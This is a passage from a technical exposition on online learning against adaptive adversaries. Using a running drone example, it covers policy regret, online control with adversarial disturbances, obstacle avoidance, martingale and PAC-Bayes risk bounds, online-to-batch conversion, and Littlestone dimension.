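Longer batches shrink the middle term but leave the algorithm fewer decisions to learn from. When R(J) grows as √J, the first term grows as √(τT). Batches of about T^(1/3) rounds balance these two terms, and the total is then of order T^(2/3).

If the adversary remembers one previous flight and the learner runs Hedge on batches of 25, the three terms are 759, 400 and 25. Together they allow 1,184 failures in 10,000 rounds, compared with 152 under ordinary regret. If the adversary remembers ten flights and the learner uses batches of 100, the total rises to 2,617.

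These figures assume that after each batch the learner finds out how every policy would have done, including how the adversary would have reacted to it. Replaying the courses in a simulator doesn't provide this information, because the adversary set those courses in response to the policy that flew. If the learner knows only its own results, the leading term of the regret bound for batched EXP3 is (m + 1)(7N ln N)^(1/3) T^(2/3). With 100 policies and a memory of one flight, this term exceeds 10,000 after 10,000 flights, so the bound guarantees nothing. It falls to 10 percentage points per flight after about 26 million flights. In 2012, Arora and colleagues did not know whether a better rate was possible.

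Later work extends the idea to games with many states. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, show that a learner cannot learn from a reasonable amount of data if the opponent has unlimited memory or changes how it responds over time. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) describes the tractable kind of opponent as a fixed rule that maps the learner's last m policies to a response, so the response stops changing once the learner has kept one policy for m episodes. Nguyen-Tang and Arora find that learning remains hard even against such an opponent when the learner has exponentially many strategies. They achieve policy regret of order √T by also assuming that the opponent responds similarly to similar strategies.

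Assuming that an adversary remembers exactly m rounds is a convenient simplification. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on the players, a bounded memory can approximate an unlimited one with a small error. In physical systems, this approximation is often reasonable because the effects of an action fade over time.

### Control under adversarial disturbances

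A gust pushes a drone off its path and the controller responds badly. If the controller is stable, the drone still returns to its path, and some time later the episode has left almost no trace. Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues (2019), in *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, use this to prove a regret bound for linear systems, which follow the equation

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ.

Here x is the state (such as position and velocity), u is the command and w is the disturbance. The learner knows the matrices A and B. At each step the adversary picks a disturbance of limited size and a convex cost that depends on the state and the command. The learner sees the cost only after acting. The comparator is the best linear controller, uₜ = −K xₜ, among those that keep the system stable.

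The regret compares the learner's cost with the cost this controller would have incurred in the states it would itself have reached. It therefore counts the effect of actions on later states. However, it holds the disturbances fixed, so it does not account for an adversary who would have sent different gusts against a different controller.

Gradient descent can't be applied to K directly, because the cost is not a convex function of it. Suppose the state and the command are single numbers, with xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + uₜ + wₜ and x₀ = 0. Under the controller uₜ = −k xₜ, the third state is

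x₃ = w₂ + (a − k) w₁ + (a − k)² w₀,

and later states contain ever higher powers of k. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by basing the command on past disturbances:

uₜ = −K xₜ + M₁ wₜ₋₁ + M₂ wₜ₋₂ + … + Mₕ wₜ₋ₕ.

K is now a fixed stabilising controller that someone supplies in advance, and the learner adjusts only the matrices M₁ to Mₕ. It can work out each disturbance afterwards, by comparing the new state with the one that the equation predicts for w = 0. In the one-number example, with K = 0,

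x₃ = w₂ + (a + M₁) w₁ + (a² + aM₁ + M₂) w₀.

No M is squared or multiplied by another, so the state is linear in the M's the learner chooses, and the cost is convex in them. The change loses little because, for any stable linear controller, some choice of the M's approximates it with an error that shrinks exponentially as h grows.

The cost still depends on every setting the learner has used, since they all contributed to the present state. In a stable system, though, past influences fade. If the influence of a past disturbance shrinks by 10% per step, less than a ten-thousandth of it is left after 88 steps. The learner can therefore ignore anything older than a number of steps proportional to log T. The cost then depends only on the last few settings, which makes the problem one of online convex optimisation with memory.

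Batching would hold the settings still for a while and then change them. Agarwal and colleagues instead change them slightly at every step. They run gradient descent on the cost that the current settings would have produced if they had been in use all along. One step moves the settings by at most ηG, so the last h settings all lie close to the current ones, and the pretence costs an amount proportional to h²η per round. The policy regret is at most

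D²/η + ηG²T + ηLGh²T,

where L measures how strongly the cost responds to one past setting. A step size proportional to 1/√T makes this of order √T, and the theorem for the full control problem gives √T log T. This beats the T^(2/3) of batching because the known equations let the learner calculate how any other settings would have performed, and because a convex set lets it move gradually.

The constants in the regret bound are large. The proof contains a factor of h^2.5/γ, where γ is the fraction by which influence shrinks per step. With γ = 0.1 and h = 88, this factor is about 730,000. Even if every other constant were 1, the bound on average regret would fall below one unit of cost only after about 500 billion steps.

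The theorem also assumes that the true A and B are known, that the disturbances are bounded and that an initial stabilising controller is available. The convexity requirement rules out a cost that is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. In exchange, the learner avoids the pessimism of H∞ control, the established engineering method, which chooses a controller for the worst possible disturbances. *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (Ramasubramanian, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) combines the two approaches by requiring every updated controller to keep the system's response to disturbances below a fixed limit.

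### Obstacle avoidance

Keeping a robot far from obstacles is also a non-convex problem, but its structure makes it solvable. In *Online Learning for Obstacle Avoidance*, Snyder, Booker and colleagues (2023) add a learned correction, of the form that Agarwal and colleagues use, to a robot's ordinary path planner. After every step, the algorithm calculates, with some random noise added, which correction would have kept the robot furthest from obstacles so far, and uses that correction next. Each calculation amounts to maximising a quadratic function over a ball, which a computer can do efficiently. The regret against the best fixed correction in hindsight is of order √T, up to logarithms.

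This bound applies to a sum of squared distances to the nearest obstacle, minus penalties for large deviations and commands. It does not count collisions. A robot that stays 2 metres clear for nine steps and hits something on the tenth scores 36 before penalties, while one that stays 1.8 metres clear for all ten scores only 32.4. The theorem therefore does not limit how often the robot crashes, which has to be measured in the experiments.

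In simulation, a racing vehicle had to pass 50 obstacles that lay on its planned path. Snyder and colleagues compared their learner with two planners: RRT*, which looks for efficient paths and replans every second, and a Hamilton–Jacobi planner, which computes a path safe against the worst disturbances. The table gives the share of runs that failed.

| Method | Random disturbances | Sinusoidal disturbances | Adversarial disturbances |
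|---|---|---|---|
| RRT* | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Online learner | 6% | 4% | 26% |
| Hamilton–Jacobi planner | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The learner was far safer than the optimistic planner but clearly less safe than the worst-case one. Its costs were only slightly lower than the worst-case planner's in gentle conditions, where it was supposed to make up for being less safe: 0.51 against 0.55 under random disturbances and 0.49 against 0.59 under sinusoidal ones, with spreads of about 0.1 on some of these figures. Under adversarial disturbances, its successful runs had higher costs, at 1.57 against 1.01.

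The learner's advantage is speed. On a four-legged robot crossing 10 metres of closely placed cylinders, it ran on board in real time. The Hamilton–Jacobi method needed a map of the obstacles in advance and several seconds for each computation, so the team computed its paths offline. In 21 runs each, the learner had 7 collisions and A*, a standard planner, had 12, with paths of almost the same length. The difference in collisions is significant only at the 10% level, and the learner's collision rate is still too high to be safe by any ordinary standard.

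### Using regret to look for the worst disturbance

Regret bounds can also apply to a learner that attacks a controller. In *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification* (Ghai, Snyder and colleagues, 2020), a learner chooses the disturbances acting on a finished controller whose code is hidden. It sets each disturbance as a linear function of the controller's recent commands to maximise the controller's total cost. For linear systems with quadratic costs, the learner's regret against the best fixed disturbance generator of this type is of order √T, again up to logarithmic factors.

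A bound of R on the learner's regret does not certify the controller, because of how Ghai and colleagues define regret. To score a rival generator, they recompute the states that its disturbances would have produced but keep the commands that the controller issued in the actual run. A real controller would have reacted to different disturbances with different commands, so the learner's cost plus R is not an upper limit on the controller's worst case.

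Suppose the learner plays the attacker, generating gusts for a controller that reacts to them. The controller has a fault that makes it cut the motors after three strong upward gusts in a row. If the learner never tries that sequence, the recorded commands are all normal. The comparison replays these commands against every rival generator, including one that would have triggered the fault, so the failure never appears. The learner can therefore have zero regret and still miss the fault.

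The rivals are also restricted to generators of a limited size that respond linearly to past commands. The method does establish a lower limit. The learner produced its disturbances in an actual run, so the controller's worst case over that class of disturbances is at least as bad as the result of that run.

Learned disturbances test a controller much better than random noise does. Ghai and colleagues compared them on 11 randomly generated linear systems, with 10 starting conditions each, and scaled the results so that the most damaging generator against each controller scored 1. Against a standard controller, the learned disturbances scored 1.00, those from H∞ theory 0.98, and gusts in random directions 0.33. Against the adaptive controller of Agarwal and colleagues, the H∞ disturbances scored 0.95 and the learned ones again scored highest. In a drone simulator, the widely used PX4 autopilot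 adapted to the fixed H∞ strategy, but the learned disturbances remained effective. Testing only with random wind would have made these controllers look much better than they are.

### Decision processes with a few adversarial steps

Linear equations describe a drone near its planned path but not a choice between routes, which theorists model as a Markov decision process. Each episode consists of H steps. At each step the learner sees one of S states and picks one of A actions, and a transition rule gives the probabilities of the next state. In the adversarial version, the adversary may change the losses and the transition rule between episodes.

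Earlier regret bounds contain a term for the total amount by which the transitions change, so they become linear if the adversary fully controls even one step in every episode. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves that sublinear regret is possible even if the adversary controls all the transitions. The regret over K episodes is of order √((SA)^H K), and the paper proves a matching lower bound. It also shows that the best policy must depend on the whole history of the episode, whereas with fixed transitions the current state is enough.

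The exponent H makes this bound too loose for practical use. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls to one unit of cost per episode only after about 10³² episodes.

*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) assumes that only a few fixed steps are vulnerable, such as one junction where an opponent can interfere, and that the other transitions follow a fixed but unknown rule. The algorithm keeps separate estimates for each possible outcome of the vulnerable steps. The adversary decides how likely each outcome at the junction is, but the probability of reaching a given state after that outcome is the same in every episode. The algorithm can therefore learn these conditional probabilities in the usual way, and only has to allow for the outcomes that the adversary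 makes possible.

The regret is then exponential only in the number of vulnerable steps. In the same example with the same simplifications, the bound falls to one unit per episode after about 110 million episodes if one step is vulnerable, and after about 3.4 billion if two are. If the learner doesn't know which steps are vulnerable, Schlisselberg and colleagues run a copy of the algorithm for every possible set of them, and the regret grows as K^(2/3) instead of √K. They suspect this can be improved.

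They also attribute the exponential regret to a lack of information. If the learner sees the adversary's full transition rule after each episode, it can run Hedge over all A^(SH) policies that assign an action to each state and step. Hedge's regret grows only with the logarithm of that number, so it is of order √(H³SK log A). In the example, about 55,000 episodes are enough to bring regret down to one unit per episode. The difficulty is now computational, because Hedge would have to keep weights for some 10¹²⁰ policies. An efficient shortcut is unlikely, because Schlisselberg and colleagues cite a 2013 proof that achieving sublinear regret is computationally hard when all the transitions are adversarial, even with this much information.

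In these models the learner returns to the same initial state at the start of every episode, so a drone that crashes in one episode is intact in the next.

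## Combining regret with concentration to bound the risk of a changing policy

A regret bound limits how many more failures the drone has than the best policy on its list, but a drone can also have few failures because it was lucky on dangerous flights. For a frozen policy on i.i.d. courses, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed failure rate is likely to be from the true probability of failure. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality does the same for the average probability of failure of a policy that changes after every flight, even if an adversary keeps changing the distribution of the courses. Adding the regret bound then limits this average over the whole run.

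This is meaningful only if the courses are partly random, so suppose that in each round the adversary chooses a distribution over courses instead of a single course. For example, it might pick the valley and the hour, while the gusts and the birds are random. It may base its choice on everything that happened in earlier rounds and on Hedge's current weights, but it can't see which policy the learner will draw.

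### Adding the two bounds

The conditional risk rₜ is the expected cost in round t given everything that happened before it. It is the probability, judged just before take-off, that the flight will crash, when the adversary has chosen its distribution but the course and the policy are not yet known. Let cₜ be the cost on the actual course, averaged over the learner's random choice of policy. This equals the total weight Hedge had given to the policies that crash on that course, so a learner with full information can calculate it after the round.

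The difference rₜ − cₜ has an expected value of zero given the past, because rₜ is defined as the expected value of cₜ. These differences form a martingale difference sequence, and their running total is a martingale. A gambler's total winnings in a fair casino are also a martingale. The gambler can change the stakes and the game after every bet, based on all earlier results, and each bet still wins nothing on average. The same property holds here even though the adversary and the learner both change the game after every round.

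The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far such a total can drift. Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues (2011), in *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales*, state it as a limit on the mean of an exponential, which independence split into a product in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. For a martingale, we deal with the last round first. Whatever happened earlier, the last factor has a conditional mean of at most exp(λ²/8), so we can replace it with that number and move on to the round before. After T steps the limit is exp(Tλ²/8), as it was for independent costs. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

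average of rₜ ≤ average of cₜ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2T ).

Hedge's regret bound limits the average of cₜ, and it does so with certainty. Together they give

average conditional risk ≤ best fixed policy's average observed cost + √( ln N / 2T ) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2T ).

The running example has 100 policies and 10,000 rounds. Suppose the best policy would have failed in 2% of the rounds, and δ is 0.01. The regret and confidence terms are each 1.5 percentage points (they are equal because N and 1/δ are both 100). With probability 0.99, the average conditional risk over the run was at most about 5.0%.

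If the adversary picks every course without randomness, cₜ equals rₜ and the confidence term is unnecessary. The limit is then 3.5%, but it adds no information to the regret bound.

### Past rounds and the next round

If the 10,000 courses had been i.i.d., the makers could have tested all 100 policies on them and frozen the best. Hoeffding's inequality, corrected for the choice among 100 policies, adds 2.1 points to that policy's 2% failure rate, which guarantees a risk of at most 4.1%. This is less than one point below the 5.0% for adversarial courses, but it applies to any future course from the same distribution, while the 5.0% covers only the 10,000 flights already made.

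An adversary can easily exploit this. It sets 9,800 courses that every policy completes, then 200 on which every policy crashes. The best policy has then failed in 2% of the rounds. The conditional risk was 100% in each of the last 200 rounds, but its average over the run is 2%, well within the limit. In round 10,001 the adversary sets another impossible course, and the drone is certain to crash. If the makers had planned for 10,001 rounds, the best policy would have 201 failures instead of 200, and the limit would be about 0.01 percentage points higher. The bound holds throughout. An adversary who knows Hedge's weights doesn't need an impossible course, because a course that defeats the few policies with most of the weight is nearly as likely to cause a crash.

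The combined bound is therefore best suited to auditing past flights. It can show that a good record was not mostly luck, which a count of crashes alone can't do, but it can't show that the next flight is safe enough to make.

### Freezing a version after the run

If the adversary uses the same distribution D in every round, the bound does extend to the future. The conditional risk in round t is then the ordinary risk, under D, of the weights Hedge used in that round. The average of these risks over the run is the risk of a drone that picks one of the 10,000 sets of weights uniformly at random and keeps it. The 5.0% therefore bounds this drone's risk on all later courses from D. The same bound holds for a drone that uses the average of the 10,000 sets, because the expected cost is linear in the weights.

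Online-to-batch conversion turns an online learner into a statistical one. In *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms* (journal version 2004), Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile proved risk bounds for any online algorithm with a bounded loss. If the loss is convex in the learner's choice, they average all the learner's choices, since the loss of the average choice is at most the average loss of the choices.

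Averaging doesn't work for crashes and neural networks, because the average of two good networks may be bad. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues instead select a single version from the run. They score each version on the courses that came after the learner produced it, add a penalty that is larger when there are fewer of those courses, and choose the version with the lowest total. An earlier method by Nick Littlestone needed a separate set of test courses to choose the version.

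After a simple correction for choosing among 10,000 versions, a version from the middle of the run, evaluated on 5,000 later courses, has a margin of 3.7 points. A version from round 9,900 has only 100 later courses and a margin of 26 points. The latest version, which has probably learned the most, has no later courses and therefore no certificate of its own.

The martingale argument works without a common distribution, but the conversion requires one when it replaces the conditional risk in round t with the risk under D. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) uses the i.i.d. sample at this step when converting an online forecaster into a fixed one.

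Suppose half the run is calm and half is windy, and policies suited to one kind of weather always crash in the other. A learner that switches quickly between them has an average conditional risk close to zero. A version picked at random from its run is equally likely to be a calm-air policy or a wind policy, so it has a 50% chance of crashing in either weather. Each version was safe in its own round, but the run doesn't bound its risk in other rounds.

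Even with i.i.d. data, converting a regret bound into a risk bound can give a looser result than necessary. *High-Probability Minimax Adaptive Estimation in Besov Spaces via Online-to-Batch* (2026) studies how to estimate an unknown function of d inputs from noisy measurements. If the function is rough (smoothness s below d/2), the best possible average regret shrinks as T^(−s/d), but the best possible excess risk on i.i.d. data shrinks faster, as T^(−2s/(2s+d)). With four inputs, a smoothness of 1 and a million measurements, these rates are about 0.032 and 0.010, ignoring constants. A learner designed for adversarial data can therefore need far more data than one designed for i.i.d. data. The paper recovers the faster rate with an online algorithm, but this takes a more careful analysis than the standard conversion.

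*Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (2026) improves the random choice of a version by replacing the uniform draw over the first half of the run with one that depends on the data. This helps most when the early versions differ widely in risk.

### Smaller margins when failures are rare

The Azuma–Hoeffding margin is the same whether the drone crashes on half its flights or hardly ever, although rare crashes fluctuate much less. A short calculation takes advantage of this. For a cost between 0 and 1 with conditional mean r, the conditional mean of exp(−λc) is at most exp(−(1 − e^(−λ)) r). Multiplying over the rounds and applying Markov's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

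(1 − e^(−λ)) Σ rₜ ≤ λ Σ cₜ + ln(1/δ).

The makers must choose λ before the run. In the example, Hedge's regret bound limits the observed total to at most 352. With that total and λ = 0.16, the conditional risks add up to at most 412, which lowers the limit on the average from 5.0% to 4.1%. If the observed total is zero, the limit is 0.3%. A sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality also lowers the i.i.d. certificate's limit from 4.1% to 2.7%, so the frozen policy keeps its advantage.

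Two recent papers on systems that learn to answer prompts from examples of correct answers use refinements of this kind. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) replaces Azuma–Hoeffding with Freedman's inequality, whose margin depends on the martingale's variance. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) bounds the mean of an exponential directly, much as above. Its confidence term for the whole run is 3 ln(1/δ), about 14 at δ = 0.01, regardless of the number of rounds. The Azuma–Hoeffding term in the drone example is 152 after 10,000 rounds and keeps growing. Both papers assume i.i.d. prompts because their goal is to certify a finished policy.

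### PAC-Bayes bounds for martingales

The bounds so far use only the learner's martingale, whereas Seldin and colleagues use one for every policy. For each policy h, they sum the differences between its conditional risk and its loss over all rounds, then bound the average of these sums under any probability distribution ρ over the policies. The bound holds for all ρ at once, so the makers may choose ρ after seeing all the data. As in the basic PAC-Bayes bound, the bound loosens as ρ diverges from a prior that they fixed beforehand.

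The simplest of these theorems allows the conditional risks to change from round to round in any way. For costs between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all ρ,

|total difference, averaged under ρ| ≤ ( KL(ρ‖prior) + ln(2/δ) ) / λ + λT/8.

If ρ puts all its weight on the best of the 100 policies, the best λ gives a margin of 2.2 points, so this policy's average conditional risk over the 10,000 rounds was at most 4.2%. The i.i.d. certificate was 4.1%, and nearly all of the difference comes from limiting deviations in both directions instead of one. Dropping independence leaves the bound almost as tight, but the 4.2% now bounds only an average over the distributions that the adversary chose, and the policy's risk under the next one could be anything.

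Seldin and colleagues also prove a sharper theorem, which lowers the 4.2% to 3.0% but requires each policy to have the same conditional risk in every round. The adversary may still create dependence, for example by making two policies crash on the same courses after a calm day and on different courses after a windy one, as long as each policy's own chance of crashing never changes. The 3.0% also applies to future rounds if this condition continues to hold. Dependence of this kind is harmless because, for any convex function of the costs, the expected value is at most what independent coin tosses with the same means would give.

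These theorems help most when the drone sees only the result of the policy it flew. To estimate how other policies would have done, the learner divides the observed loss by the probability it gave to the policy it used, and assigns zero to the others. These estimates are right on average, and their accumulated errors form martingales. But if a crash counts as a loss of 1, a policy chosen with probability 1% gets an estimated loss of 100 whenever it crashes. Bounds based only on the range of the estimates therefore become very loose, so Seldin and colleagues give a version based on the variance.

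### Online PAC-Bayes learning

A mixture ρ chosen after the run is still one fixed mixture. Haddouche and Guedj (2022), in *Online PAC-Bayes Learning*, let the mixture change in every round and bound the sum of the conditional risks that the learner actually ran. If Qₜ is the distribution from which the learner draws its policy in round t, and it depends only on earlier rounds, their bound for costs between 0 and 1 is

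Σ conditional risk of Qₜ ≤ Σ observed cost of Qₜ + λT/2 + ln(1/δ)/λ.

They require no assumptions about the data, and the cost need not be convex. The right-hand side has no divergence term and no term for the number of policies, because each Qₜ was fixed before its course was revealed, which makes every round a new test.

This means the bound applies to a drone that updates a neural network with millions of weights after every flight. Unlike a recomputed PAC-Bayes certificate, the online bound does not depend on how far the weights move from the prior. With the best λ, 10,000 flights and a delta of 0.01, the margin is 3.0 points. The Azuma–Hoeffding margin of 1.5 points also applies here, and the difference comes only from constants in the proof.

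After the run, the makers can bound the drone's average conditional risk from the number of crashes alone, without regret, a list of policies or simulator replays. If it crashed on 250 of its 10,000 flights, that risk was at most 2.5% plus 1.5 percentage points, or 4.0%. The regret term matters before the run, when nobody knows how often the drone will crash, because it bounds the number of crashes relative to the best fixed policy's record. There is no such bound here for a neural network, because Hedge's regret bound applies to a fixed list of policies and gradient descent's to convex losses.

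Haddouche and Guedj also cover a learner that scores each new version on the course it has just learned from. This score is too favourable, so in every round the bound adds the divergence between the new version and the old one, divided by λ. The update that minimises the score plus this penalty is Hedge's rule, with λ as the learning rate. The same formula therefore follows whether the aim is to limit regret against an adversary or to avoid overfitting to the latest course.

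### Bounds that hold at every moment

The Azuma–Hoeffding bound requires the makers to fix the number of rounds in advance. If they instead recompute it after each flight and publish the first result that meets their target, the 1% limit on the probability of error no longer holds. Each bound is wrong with probability at most 1%, but the probability that at least one of thousands is wrong can be much higher. If the risk is constant and strictly between 0 and 1, the bound is certain to fail eventually if the run continues indefinitely. This is a practical problem for a drone that never stops learning, because its run has no set end.

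Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, solve it with an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Consider a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays games that are fair or worse. Markov's inequality gives at most a 1% chance that the gambler has $100 or more at a given moment. Ville's inequality gives the same 1% for the chance that the gambler ever has $100. The fortune in question here is

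exp( λ Σ (rₜ − cₜ) − λ²t/8 ),

which starts at 1 and, by the step used in the proof of Azuma–Hoeffding, never grows on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, it therefore stays below 1/δ forever. Taking logarithms gives a bound on the average conditional risk after every round t, with a margin of λ/8 + ln(1/δ)/(λt).

If the makers tune λ for 10,000 flights, the margin after 10,000 flights is still 1.5 percentage points. The bound now also holds at all other times, although it is looser there than a bound tuned for those times. Averaging the fortune over many values of λ makes the bound's tightness more even over time. A cruder method gives flight t its own error probability of δ/(t(t+1)), like the schedule for certifying successive versions. The table gives the margins in percentage points for δ = 0.01.

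| Method | 1,000 flights | 10,000 flights | 100,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of flights fixed in advance | 4.8 | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| Valid at all times, λ tuned for 10,000 flights | 8.3 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| Valid at all times, averaged over λ | 6.8 | 1.8 | 0.59 |
| Valid at all times, separate δ for each flight | 9.6 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

Chugg and colleagues dismiss the last method as too loose. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, point out that it makes any existing PAC-Bayes bound valid at all times, and they think it loosens the bound only slightly. How much it loosens the bound depends on the posterior's divergence from the prior. The table assumes no divergence, and there the method more than doubles the margin at 10,000 flights. If a neural network's posterior has a divergence of 500 from the prior, the divergence accounts for most of the margin,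 and the method raises it only from about 15.9 points to 16.2.

The general theorem of Chugg and colleagues allows the posterior to change after every round, but it bounds a different quantity from Haddouche and Guedj's. It bounds the current posterior's average conditional risk over all past rounds, including those in which the learner was using a different posterior. For the drone, this is the danger that today's version would have posed on the distributions of every earlier day. Haddouche and Guedj bound the danger that each day's version posed on its own day. Neither bound covers tomorrow's risk, but makers need the first to tell whether an update has made the drone less able to handle earlier conditions, while the second describes the risk that people on the ground were exposed to.

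Most of these bounds need no explicit assumption about how the data arise, but Chugg and colleagues warn that there is "no free lunch", because the costs must instead have well-behaved conditional distributions. Costs between 0 and 1 always meet this requirement. If a cost could be arbitrarily large, such as the damage from a crash in a city, the bound could hold but be meaningless. When the conditional risk keeps changing, Chugg and colleagues also need a constant λ to isolate its plain average. They then have to combine separate bounds for stretches of increasing length to make the margin shrink to zero over an endless run.

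### Using regret to prove generalisation bounds

Regret can also help with the older problem of a fixed policy on i.i.d. data. Lugosi and Neu use it to bound the generalisation error, which is the difference between a trained policy's risk and its average cost on the training courses. Lugosi and Neu imagine a game with one round for each training course:

1. An online learner chooses a probability distribution over policies, having seen only the earlier courses.
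2. Each policy gets a cost equal to its actual cost on the next course minus its true risk.
3. The learner pays the average of these costs under its distribution.

No strategy can win or lose on average in this game, because every policy's cost has a mean of zero and the learner chooses before the course comes up. Its total cost is a martingale. The comparator is the policy that training eventually produces. If that policy fails on 2% of 1,000 training courses but has a true risk of 5%, its total cost in the game is −30. The learner's total is close to zero, so its regret is about 30. If some learner can guarantee a regret of at most 20 in this game, a gap of three points is impossible, apart from the learner's own luck. In general,

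generalisation error = regret / n − learner's average cost.

The learner needs the true risk of every policy, which is unavailable in practice, but nobody has to run it because the proof only requires that a low-regret algorithm exists. If the learner is Hedge, the regret bound contains the divergence between the trained posterior and Hedge's starting weights, and the result is a PAC-Bayes bound. The regret bound holds against every adversary, so it also applies to this problem, which has no adversary.

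The simplest bounds of this type are loose. *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions* (Abélès, Clerico and Neu, 2024) restates the result for Hedge, and in that form the margin for the best of 100 policies on 1,000 courses is 19 points, compared with 8.2 for the basic PAC-Bayes bound. The method is valuable because a different imaginary learner gives a different measure of distance between posterior and prior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite for a single deterministic policy under a continuous prior. Lugosi and Neu obtain bounds that instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move and can remain finite in that case.

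Online-to-batch conversion compares the learner with the best policy in the class, so it needs an algorithm with low regret against every policy. Lugosi and Neu point out that such algorithms exist only for classes of limited complexity. In their game, the learner needs low regret only against the policy that training produced.

*Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) applies the same idea to confidence sequences, which are ranges for an unknown parameter that remain valid at every moment. In one version, the online algorithm is again used only in the proof. In another, the statistician runs the algorithm and uses its output to centre each range. The connection between regret and such bounds was new a few years ago, but the current edition of Orabona's textbook has sections on deriving both PAC-Bayes and time-uniform bounds from regret.

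### Data whose dependence fades with time

Real test flights are rarely independent. If it is windy this morning, it will probably be windy this afternoon, but today's wind has little bearing on next month's. Abélès and colleagues extend the imaginary game to such mixing data, in which the influence of the past fades. They assume that the data are stationary, so each course on its own has the same distribution. They also assume that, for every policy, the expected cost of a course given everything up to d rounds earlier is at most φ(d) below the policy's true risk, where φ(d) shrinks as d grows.

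The proof introduces a delay. The imaginary learner has to choose its distribution without seeing the most recent courses, so that those it has seen are at least d rounds old and nearly irrelevant to the next one. Its average cost is then no longer a martingale, but it is close to one. The delayed learner can be d copies of an ordinary one, each of which handles every d-th round, and its regret is at most d times the regret of one copy over n/d rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ,

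generalisation error ≤ delayed regret / n + φ(d) + √( 2d ln(1/δ) / n ).

A longer delay reduces φ(d) but increases the other two terms. If φ(d) shrinks exponentially, as exp(−d/τ), a delay of about τ ln n is enough for n flights. With τ = 10 flights and n = 10,000, the delay is 93, and the flights are equivalent to roughly 108 independent ones. The last term alone rises from 3.0 percentage points to 29, and getting it back to 3.0 would take about 1.4 million flights. If φ(d) shrinks only as a power of d, the bound falls even more slowly. For example, when φ(d) is proportional to 1/d, the bound falls with the cube root of the number of flights instead of the square root.

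In the same year, Chatterjee and colleagues proposed an approach that avoids the delay but requires smooth costs and a learner whose choices change very little from round to round. Abélès and colleagues need neither assumption and obtain tighter bounds. They also cover policies with their own memory, such as recurrent neural networks, provided the memory fades.

Unlike the martingale bounds, a bound for mixing data certifies future flights, but it requires the data to be stationary. That assumption is much more realistic for the weather within a season than for an opponent. The neighbour who hangs nets across every later course after seeing one flight violates both stationarity and mixing, because the distribution changes permanently and the effect of that flight never fades.

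## How much freedom the adversary can have

Hedge's regret bound grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, so it sets no limit on regret when that number is infinite. Most families of policies are infinite because they have continuous parameters. Such families can often still be learned from i.i.d. data, but an unrestricted adversary can make even a family with one continuous parameter impossible to learn.

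### Thresholds and binary search

Suppose the drone measures the wind before each flight, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each rule has a threshold θ, and under that rule the drone takes off if the reading is at most θ and stays down otherwise. A rule errs if the drone would take off and crash, or would stay down when flying would have been safe. The drone always finds out afterwards which decision was right. Suppose also that one threshold gives the right decision every time.

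*Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) describes a cautious learner for this problem. The learner takes off only if the wind is no stronger than on some earlier safe day. It never crashes, and its only errors are staying grounded when the wind is safe but stronger than on every earlier safe day. If the wind readings are i.i.d., each of the first t is equally likely to be the highest safe one, so the learner makes this error in round t with probability at most 1/t. The expected number of errors over 10,000 rounds is therefore less than ten.

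An adversary can do far more damage with a binary search:

1. The first reading is 0.5. If the learner takes off, the adversary makes the flight unsafe, so the right threshold is below 0.5.
2. The second reading is 0.25. If the learner stays down, the adversary makes the flight safe, so the right threshold is at least 0.25.
3. The third reading is 0.375. If the learner takes off, the adversary makes the flight unsafe, which leaves thresholds from 0.25 up to 0.375.

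Each round halves the interval but never empties it, so some threshold always fits every outcome so far. A learner that decides at random does only a little better, because the adversary can settle every outcome in advance by tossing coins. Any learner then errs with probability one half in each round. After 10,000 rounds its expected regret is 5,000, and its expected regret per round stays at one half however long it learns. The cautious learner still wouldn't crash, but it would stay on the ground on about 5,000 safe days.

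Two measures of a class of rules capture the difference. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label one reading either way, but no threshold allows takeoff in the stronger of two winds and forbids it in the weaker. Any class with a finite VC dimension is learnable from i.i.d. data.

The Littlestone dimension lets each point depend on the labels of the earlier ones, so the points form a binary tree. The dimension is the depth of the deepest tree in which every path agrees with some rule in the class. For thresholds, the binary search gives such a tree of any depth, so the dimension is infinite. A learner can achieve sublinear regret against an unrestricted adversary exactly when the Littlestone dimension L is finite, and the best possible regret is then of order √(LT). Some algorithms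 that ask a mentor for help rely on the same dimensions.

Real sensors have limited precision, so they give only finitely many readings. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) points out that thresholds on n possible readings have a Littlestone dimension of log₂ n. For a 16-bit wind sensor this is 16, and Hedge over all the distinct thresholds has a regret of at most 235 in 10,000 rounds. Limited precision helps much less with large policies. Networks with a million 16-bit weights also form a finite class, but Hedge's regret bound for that class falls to one percentage point per round only after about 55 billion rounds, even if a computer could store a weight for every possible network, as Hedge requires.

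### Fitting coin tosses

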